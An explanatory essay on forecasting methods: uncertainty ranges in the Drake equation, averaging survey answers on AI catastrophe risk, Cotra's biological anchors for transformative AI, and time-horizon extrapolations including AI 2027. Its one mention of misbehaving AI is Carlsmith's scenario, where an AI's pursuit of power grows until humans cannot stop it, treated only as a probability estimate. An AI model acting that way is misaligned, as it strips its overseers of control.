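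New evidence also mainly changes the estimate of the factor with the widest range. In the calculations by Sandberg and colleagues, the lack of any sign of aliens lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between seven and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that seeing no aliens is weak evidence that humanity will soon destroy itself, since rare life explains it just as well.

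Wide ranges also increase the gap between the mean and the median. In the three-factor example, the mean of the product is about 31 times its median, so a forecaster who reports an "average" from such a model should say whether it is the mean or the median.

### Criticism of the ranges

Because one factor decides the result, critics have focused on its range. James Fodor, in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), argues that the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude has no clear justification, and that early life probably had chemical help that made random assembly unnecessary. When he gave the origin of life a range based on published estimates, as the original simulation does for most other factors, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell almost to zero, but the chance of being alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%.

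Fodor prefers a range of 0.01 to 1 for the fraction of habitable planets with life, partly because life appeared early in Earth's history. He also counts habitable moons. His version gives a 6% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and effectively no chance that they are alone in the observable universe. One reader replied that even these results largely remove the Fermi paradox. The median in Fodor's model is about 10,000 civilisations among some 300 billion stars, or one for every 30 million stars, so the nearest could easily be too far away for us to notice.

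His rerun of the original model gave a 47% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, instead of 52% and 38%. The difference probably comes from the units. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms is only about 22 orders of magnitude, and entering that figure gives roughly 48% and 27%.

The literature exercise has a different weakness. Resampling measures how much published guesses vary, which is a good measure of scientific uncertainty only if the guesses rest on evidence. Fodor looked up the lowest published estimates for life and intelligence, which produce much of the pessimistic tail. Four of the six he could check did not match their sources. One was an estimate of something else, and another came from a table meant only as an illustration. He did not check the high estimates, which may be no better.

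Fodor also considers the method biased, because a fraction can't be more than 1 but can be as small as anyone likes. Another reader objected that multiplying probabilities isn't biased, which is true if the ranges are right. But because of the limit at 1, a forecaster who widens a range to express more doubt also lowers its mean. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, a range of 0.1 to 1 has a mean of 0.39, while a range of 0.001 to 1 has a mean of 0.14. The lower mean is especially misleading if the doubt comes from discovering a new way for life to begin, since an additional route can only make life more common.

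Ranges also cannot correct an equation that omits something important. The Drake equation counts civilisations without considering how far away they are. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) calculates the chance that a signal from another civilisation has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years that humans could have detected one. In its model, life on each planet advances through four stages at random and sometimes falls back, and signals fade out beyond a certain distance. Across a wide range of inputs, the median chance of contact was below 42%. It was below 6% when life was assumed to usually take about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age, as it did on Earth. These medians depend on the chosen ranges, but the model can explain the lack of detected signals without making life extraordinarily rare.

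### When ranges change the answer

Unlike in the toy model, replacing numbers with ranges usually does not cause a large change in the forecast for a single event. Suppose that an event requires two steps, and the forecaster thinks the chance of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, which average 25%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 50%, also gives 25%.

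This holds for any number of steps, as long as learning the true chance of one step would reveal nothing about the others. The mean of the product then equals the product of the means. A forecaster could put a wide range around each of the ten probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's model, keep the same averages, and still get 0.4%.

A range should have the same mean as the single number it replaces. Someone whose range runs from 0.001 to 1 might use its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.03, as a point estimate. But if each order of magnitude is equally likely, the mean is 0.14. Two such factors multiply to 0.001 with midpoints and 0.021 with means, so the forecast rises about twentyfold after switching to ranges because the midpoint was the wrong single number to use.

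Ranges matter when the question is non-linear, meaning that equal changes in an input do not produce equal changes in the output. In the toy galaxy, doubling the expected number of civilisations from 100 to 200 hardly affects the chance of an empty galaxy, which was already close to zero, but reducing the number to one raises that chance to 37%. The low values in the range therefore affect the answer much more than the high ones. With only one star, the chance of a civilisation would be one in a billion whether or not we used ranges.

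Arrival dates are also non-linear in the growth rate. Suppose computation must grow by six orders of magnitude before transformative AI is possible. At half an order of magnitude a year, this takes 12 years. If growth is instead equally likely to be a quarter or three-quarters of an order of magnitude a year, the average rate is the same, but the wait is either 24 or 8 years, which averages 16. The chance of reaching the required computation within 10 years rises from zero to 50%.

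Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a range in this way to estimate a 16% chance of success for the step about running costs in their ten-step model. If they had used only the middle of their range for the computation an AGI needs, about the equivalent of one human brain, the step would have had almost no chance of success.

Correlation between the factors also makes ranges matter, as in the earlier example of easy and hard worlds. If the two steps that each have a 20% or an 80% chance always share the same one, their product averages 34% instead of 25%. In general,

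$$\text{mean}(XY) = \text{mean}(X) \times \text{mean}(Y) + \text{cov}(X, Y)$$

where the covariance, the last term, is positive if $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. Point estimates leave this term out.

### A test on AI catastrophe

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the method to the chance that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that someone builds AGI. Bates based the essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, on a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which six events must all happen. Among them are that developers find safe AI much harder to build than unsafe AI, and that an AI's pursuit of power grows until humans cannot stop it. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had also entered.

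Bates asked readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, and 42 replied. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six probabilities, as in the literature exercise for the Drake equation. It did this 5,000 times.

Combining typical answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The essay's headline figure after the simulation was 1.6%, and just over half of the simulated products were below 3%. Bates concluded that the community had overestimated the risk by almost an order of magnitude, because a single low probability keeps the product low even if the other probabilities are high.

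A catastrophe of this kind is a single event, so independent ranges should not have changed its probability. One commenter predicted this and asked Bates to multiply the arithmetic means of the answers to each step. The result was 9.74%, close to 9.65%, the arithmetic mean of the simulation's products. Bates attributes the small difference to missing answers.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from using a different average, the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows how much the choice of average changes the result.

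| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Many forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to pool experts' opinions, and some evidence suggests that it works well for that. But it gives the wrong odds for a bet when the range describes one person's uncertainty. Another commenter gave the example of a game in which the player's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The player will win 25% of such games on average, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player would gain an average of $5 a game, but a player who believed the 9% figure would refuse the bet.

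Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue, and that the essay's main point was how widely the risk might vary. But the claim that earlier estimates were too high depends on which average is used. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, all 44 who answered gave a figure above 1.6%.

The last row of the table keeps each person's six answers together, which raises the ordinary average from 9.65% to 17.3%. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and mixing different people's answers removes this correlation. For example, suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their own forecasts are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation, but considered the effect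 in this survey too small to undermine the result.

A few extreme answers also had a large influence. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, as a reader suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

The range is also hard to interpret. Bates describes the simulated products as possible worlds, and recommends that funders pay for research to find out whether ours is a low-risk or a high-risk world. But a survey measures disagreement between people. Suppose everyone gave a step a 50% probability. Some might think the outcome depends on pure chance, and others that the step is either almost certain or almost impossible, though they can't tell which. Research could settle the matter only if the second group is right, but the survey would record the same answer from both groups.

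## Turning order-of-magnitude bounds on computation into a date

A threshold model converts a range of possible computing requirements into a range of dates, using the amount of computation available now and the rate at which it grows. Forecasters usually measure both in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If an algorithm invented since 2020 halves the computation needed for a given result, each FLOP performed with it counts as two FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

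Suppose that effective compute is $C$ today and multiplies by $m$ each year. After $t$ years it is $C \times m^t$. Setting this equal to the requirement, $R$, and taking logarithms gives

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R/C)}{\log_{10} m}$$

The fraction divides the gap in orders of magnitude by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If transformative AI requires 10³⁵, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. Dividing 12 by 0.556 gives about 22 years, or a date of 2042.

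An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves this date by only 1.8 years, but an error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every order of magnitude. Twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 12 years at tenfold growth. Actual growth since 2020 has been much faster than 3.6-fold a year.

### The computation needed to train a brain-sized model

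The requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, who estimated how much computation researchers would have needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her test for "transformative" was a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from about 3% to about 30% a year. Her main method assumes that such a model would be somewhat larger than a human brain, and that its need for training data would grow with its size in the same way as for existing models. The formula is

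$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{0.8}$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $K P^{0.8}$ is the number of training examples, where $K$ is about 1,700. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience each example needs before we can tell whether the model did well.

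Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, three billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. The result is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with little commercial value.

For a transformative model she used 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, both 100,000 times larger than in the game example. With the same one-hour horizon, each second of training takes 100,000 times as much computation and the model needs 10,000 times as many examples, so the training requirement rises to about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

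Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A long horizon might be necessary because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years. If developers have to train it into a model in a similar way, they may need to watch each model for months or years to tell which of two learns better.

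Developers can avoid long training horizons by rewarding a model for steps that human judges expect to help later. They can also train it on short pieces of reasoning and have it chain them together. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a model that learns only to write a good next sentence and can then write a whole essay by repeating that step. A short horizon is sometimes enough. Games of Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to beat strong human players with a training horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

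A real task probably mixes skills with different horizons. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that take 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The difference is about five orders of magnitude, or nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Nobody had good evidence about the share. Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers considered this the most contentious part of the analysis.

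### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three equal bands on a logarithmic scale and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses based on different biological quantities. The table gives her median requirement and probability for each hypothesis. The last column applies the formula for $t$ with constant 3.6-fold growth from 2020, which Cotra did not assume.

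| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Date at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 |
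| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% | not this century |

Some later accounts give other figures. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, for example, has 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor.

The weights are Cotra's judgments, and she accepted that other people's might differ, but she had some evidence for a few of them. Under the genome anchor, for example, a model needs only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. A mouse's genome is almost the same size. If the anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, yet researchers who had tried to train models that learn this way had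 not come close to succeeding. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The weights below the medium-horizon anchor add up to 35%, as do the weights above it, so the overall median is close to that anchor's median. Astral Codex Ten found that removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast.

### Why Cotra's median is later than 2042

To turn the computation requirement into a date, Cotra forecast how much computation companies could afford to use for training. In her central forecast, the price of computation halved every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

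Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that researchers in 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than its developers had used, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can tune their algorithms for a well-defined test of image recognition but not for a transformative task that no system can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

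The next table combines these inputs. It assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years and that the American economy, worth $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training FLOP | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 times | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 64 times | 10³¹ |
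| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 1,000 times | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 2055 | $590 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 10³³ | 16,000 times | 2 × 10³⁷ |

From GPT-3 to 2035, effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, close to the rate used in the simple division. Growth then slows to 2.3-fold a year, because companies have finished catching up from GPT-3's tiny budget and spending reaches its limit in about 2042. After 2045, growth is only 1.8-fold a year. Effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP in 2046, four years later than it would with constant growth.

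The median from Cotra's full calculation is later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky rounds the median to 2055. The remaining gap probably comes from details the table leaves out, such as the wide range around each anchor and the separate rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assigned to each.

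These are dates when somebody could afford the computation. Karnofsky points out that developers must also design training that gives a model an enormous number of attempts at the right tasks, which may prove harder than paying for the chips. But researchers might find a far more efficient method before those dates. Cotra therefore considers her probabilities likely to be too high for the next few years and too low for dates more than 50 years away.

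### Estimates of the brain's computation

Five of the six anchors, all but the evolution anchor, use an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed a transformative model would need ten times that in case human designs are less efficient than the brain. She relied on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each carrying a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary.

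Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ is at least five orders of magnitude above Cotra's. Their model uses the estimate to calculate the cost of running an AGI, while Cotra's uses it to calculate the computation needed to train a model, where it has a larger effect. In her method, a brain-sized model that performs more computation per second also has more parameters, and so needs more training examples. Raising the brain estimate by five orders of magnitude raises the computation per second by five orders of magnitude and the number of examples by four. The training requirement for the short, medium and long horizons therefore rises by nine orders of magnitude, which takes another 16 years at 3.6-fold growth a year.

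Comparing AI systems with animals gives a rough check on these figures. By Cotra's estimates, GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's brain, and the large models of a few years earlier were closer to a honeybee's. If AI systems can do more than animals with brains of the same size, the estimate of what a human-level system needs is probably too high. Karnofsky describes a comparison by Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, who concluded that AI systems could match the most impressive abilities of honeybees with about a thousandth of the computation. But a bee arguably does a wider variety of things than those systems did, so the true difference in computation may be much smaller.

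### When an anchor is a bound

An anchor works as an upper bound if there is good reason to think that much computation would be enough for transformative AI, and as a lower bound if there is good reason to think anything less would fail. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set such bounds, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it.

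The evolution anchor is meant as an upper bound. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a developer with enough computation to repeat the whole search should be able to produce it too. To estimate how much computation that would take, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time and that each had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which adds up to about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

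Cotra expected developers to need much less computation than the bound. The training run for AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP. At the rate above, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second, far too little time to produce even a jellyfish. Natural populations are also far larger than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. Karnofsky adds that the bound should persuade even people who think human reasoning has a unique quality that present methods cannot reproduce, because repeating evolution ought to produce that quality again.

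The bound can still fail, because the estimate covers only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution also had an environment, which a developer would have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates of the extra computation this would take. Simulating Earth at the molecular level would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP, while an approach based on thermodynamics gives 10⁴⁵. Training an intelligent agent would presumably not require simulating every molecule. One commenter on the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* guessed that a better design could reduce the computation by six orders of magnitude, and added that AI development would never get anywhere near the evolution anchor anyway.

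The bound could also fail because of the observer selection effect that arose with the Drake equation and the extinction record. Evolution may have been lucky on Earth, so a developer who repeated the search once might not succeed. The same survey of critiques includes an estimate that allowing for this could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

The nervous systems themselves could hardly have performed much more computation than Cotra assumed. The survey estimates how much energy was available to living things and how much computation a human body or brain gets from each unit of energy. This gives two limits, 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both slightly below her 10⁴¹. The dispute is therefore mainly about the environment and luck.

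The argument for the lifetime anchor as a lower bound is that people are unlikely to design a system that learns more efficiently than a child. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. It also starts with advantages from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces and learn languages. AI systems learn much less efficiently. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra therefore set the median requirement for this anchor a thousand times higher than the brain's total.

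Cotra also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence, more specifically than Davidson's count of failed years. Several companies could have afforded 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020. If that were enough for a transformative model, one of them would probably have trained it, or at least earned enormous sums from something close to it. She therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

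This lower bound is weaker than the upper one. An artificial system could learn more efficiently than a child, just as aircraft fly faster than birds. The market argument also assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity, but in 2020 few had tried training runs anywhere near as large as they could afford. The 5% weight is low even for someone with no opinion about the anchors. Spreading 85% of the probability evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude from AlphaStar to evolution would put about 24% below 10²⁸ FLOP.

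### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI proposed the direct approach, which derives an upper bound without any biology. It starts from the scaling laws of language models. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more computation.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. Even a perfect model has some loss, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The excess over this minimum, $\varepsilon$, is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives a perfect judge that a human wrote it instead of the model. To be 99% sure, starting from even odds, the judge needs evidence of about 4.6 in the same units, so the number of tokens needed is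 roughly

$$k \approx \frac{4.6}{\varepsilon}$$

If the judge could read an entire scientific paper without being able to tell whether the model or a scientist wrote it, the model could write papers as well as the scientists it imitates, which should be enough to automate much of research. The computation needed for such a model is an upper bound because a system could do useful science without copying human writing so exactly.

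Under the best-known scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, a model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP has an excess loss of about 0.25, so a perfect judge would need only 18 tokens to tell its text from human text. With the best balance between model size and data, the excess loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.154. Making the judge need ten times as many tokens therefore takes about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of computation.

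A paper might have 10,000 tokens. To write one that a perfect judge couldn't distinguish from a human's, the model would need about 4 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to the evolution anchor. Human judges are imperfect, and if they need 50 times as much text as a perfect judge to tell the difference, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the short-horizon anchor. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the lower requirement would be met about 20 years earlier.

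The direct approach replaces the brain estimate and the horizon length with quantities that researchers can measure by testing how well people tell human text from a model's. But both figures extend the scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it. And if the judge is only human, the model might pass while making subtle mistakes that ruin its research, in which case the requirement would not be an upper bound.

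### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra forecast spending, hardware and algorithms as trends that AI itself does not affect. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, AI systems help design better chips and algorithms as they take over a growing share of cognitive work, and companies spend more on training because the systems are useful. The growth rate in the threshold formula then rises as effective compute approaches the requirement.

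If AI assistance doubled the pace of growth for the last four of the twelve orders of magnitude in the earlier example, the total time would fall from about 22 years to 18. The first eight would still take 14.4 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but the last four would take 3.6 years instead of 7.2. The saving would be larger in Cotra's forecast because growth has slowed by then. On the path in the table above, the last four take about 11 years, from 2035 to 2046, so doubling the pace would save more than five.

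According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's additions moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. How much AI assistance helps depends on whether it runs into bottlenecks, which Christiano and Sanders disagreed about.

### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought Cotra's choice to compare computation was no better justified, even though it seems more sensible.

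He also doubted that anyone could express future discoveries as a steady gain in efficiency. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, he argued that such a model implies a gain of about 50-fold between the period before deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and 2021. If so, researchers with the old techniques and 50 times as much computation should have been able to match any 2021 system, which he found absurd. The review suggests in reply that Cotra's forecast covers normal progress in algorithms but not changes of paradigm.

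Under that reply, the median may be wrong, but the upper bounds still hold. A new paradigm can only lower the computation required, because developers could still use the old one. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. His objection is stronger against the later anchors as estimates of when AI will arrive than against the claim that their amounts of computation would be enough.

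The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounts to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computation in general. If that price keeps falling indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to repeat evolution. The first table of anchors supports the objection. The highest requirement is ten trillion times the lowest, but at constant growth the dates are only 23 years apart.

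Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast assumes some things in the background, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when there will be enough computation if the trend continues. This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but a meteor strike is very unlikely within a few decades, whereas chipmakers could well run into physical limits. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025 and Cotra's other trends continued, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2066 instead of 2046. A forecast meant to cover all possibilities therefore has to include the probability that the trend ends, as well as the date implied if it continues.

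## Finding which assumptions decide the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes a model's inputs or structure and records how far the output moves. A tenfold error in the computation needed for transformative AI would move Cotra's date by only a few years, but if computing prices stopped falling, it would move by about twenty.

### Testing a model

In the simplest test, the forecaster sets every input to its central value, then moves one at a time to the low and high ends of its plausible range, resetting it before moving the next. For example, Davidson's semi-informative priors formula gives a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and calendar years as trials. The table shows how that figure changes when one of these inputs is changed.

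| Change | Chance of AGI, 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 8.9% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.6% |
| Start in 2000 | 4.8% |

Varying the first-trial probability across its range changes the answer about sixfold, while varying the other inputs hardly changes it. Someone with a month to improve this forecast would therefore do better to study the reference classes behind the first-trial probability than to work out when AI research began.

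Changing one input at a time misses interactions. Moving the start to 2000 adds 0.6 percentage points at 1/300 but 3 points at 1/100, because early failures lower the forecast more when the prior is optimistic. To catch such effects, forecasters vary all the inputs together, usually with Monte Carlo sampling. They can then compare runs in which one input was high with runs in which it was low.

Joint sampling also has limits. If the forecaster enters a single number for an input, the runs can't show how much that input affects the answer, however doubtful the number is. If the computer draws two related inputs independently, many runs combine values that would not occur together. Every run also uses the same equations, so the results don't show how much the answer depends on them.

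The forecaster therefore also has to change the model's structure, preferably to one that fits the known facts equally well. When Davidson defined a trial by computation instead of by calendar year, his central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, outside the range in the table. These tests cover only alternatives somebody has thought of, so a model that passes them may still be wrong.

### From a time horizon to a date

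Forecasts based on time horizons show how much a predicted date can depend on a structural choice. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

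A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works. When an AI system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $T$ months, it takes $\log_2(H/H_0)$ doublings to reach a target $H$, so

$$\text{date} = \text{now} + T \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

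This is a threshold model with task length in place of computation. Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours, which for much of 2026 was the longest METR thought its tasks could measure reliably, and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times the current horizon, or about seven doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the wait is 28 months. METR's estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 gives about 20 months, and the 196 days that METR (2026) found for the full series since 2019 gives 45 months.

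Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for $n$ doublings is

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = T \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

The fraction stays below 10 however large $n$ is, so the total wait is always less than ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon passes every target within 40 months. The table compares this curve with the three constant rates.

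| Target | 196 days | 4 months | 89 days | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 22 months | 14 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 45 months | 28 months | 20 months | 21 months |
| Ten work-years | 66 months | 41 months | 30 months | 26 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 109 months | 68 months | 50 months | 33 months |

The choice of curve changes the forecast by two months for a target of one work-month, but for distant targets it matters more than any other assumption. Raising the target from one work-year to 1,000 work-years adds 40 months if the doubling time stays at four months, but only 12 on the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve reaches a million work-years in 38 months.

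The choice of target hardly affects the forecast in the accelerating model, but it matters under a different curve. If each doubling took 10% *more* time than the last, reaching work-year tasks would take 38 months, and the wait would grow without limit as the target tasks got longer. A forecaster who tested only the accelerating model's inputs would miss this.

### The curve in AI 2027

The accelerating curve comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in that year. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with a supporting model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The authors considered 2027 a plausible date, but none of them gave it as their median.

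The simpler of their two methods extrapolated the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each gave roughly a 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about the same to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. But Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. The next table applies the formulas above to both targets, before the model's other adjustments.

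| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's (1.5 months of work) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland's (10 years of work) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference shifts the forecast by 28 months on the constant curve but only 8 months on the accelerating one.

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation behind the accelerating curve, which the forecast had described only in words. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction $\alpha$, and the first takes $T_0$, the horizon after time $t$ is

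$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite at $t = T_0/\alpha$. With AI 2027's values, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula has no meaning beyond that point. When titotal, a computational physicist, entered the year 2030, it returned a complex number.

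The date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon or the target. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds almost 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

AI 2027 sampled many of its inputs jointly, but fixed $\alpha$ at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every run. Its simulations therefore couldn't show how much the results depended on $\alpha$, which titotal considers one of the most influential inputs in the model.

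The authors gave several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, so correcting for them would weaken the case, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that horizons had grown faster since 2024. But companies had only recently started training models to act as agents, and METR had warned that the gain from this training might be a one-time gain.

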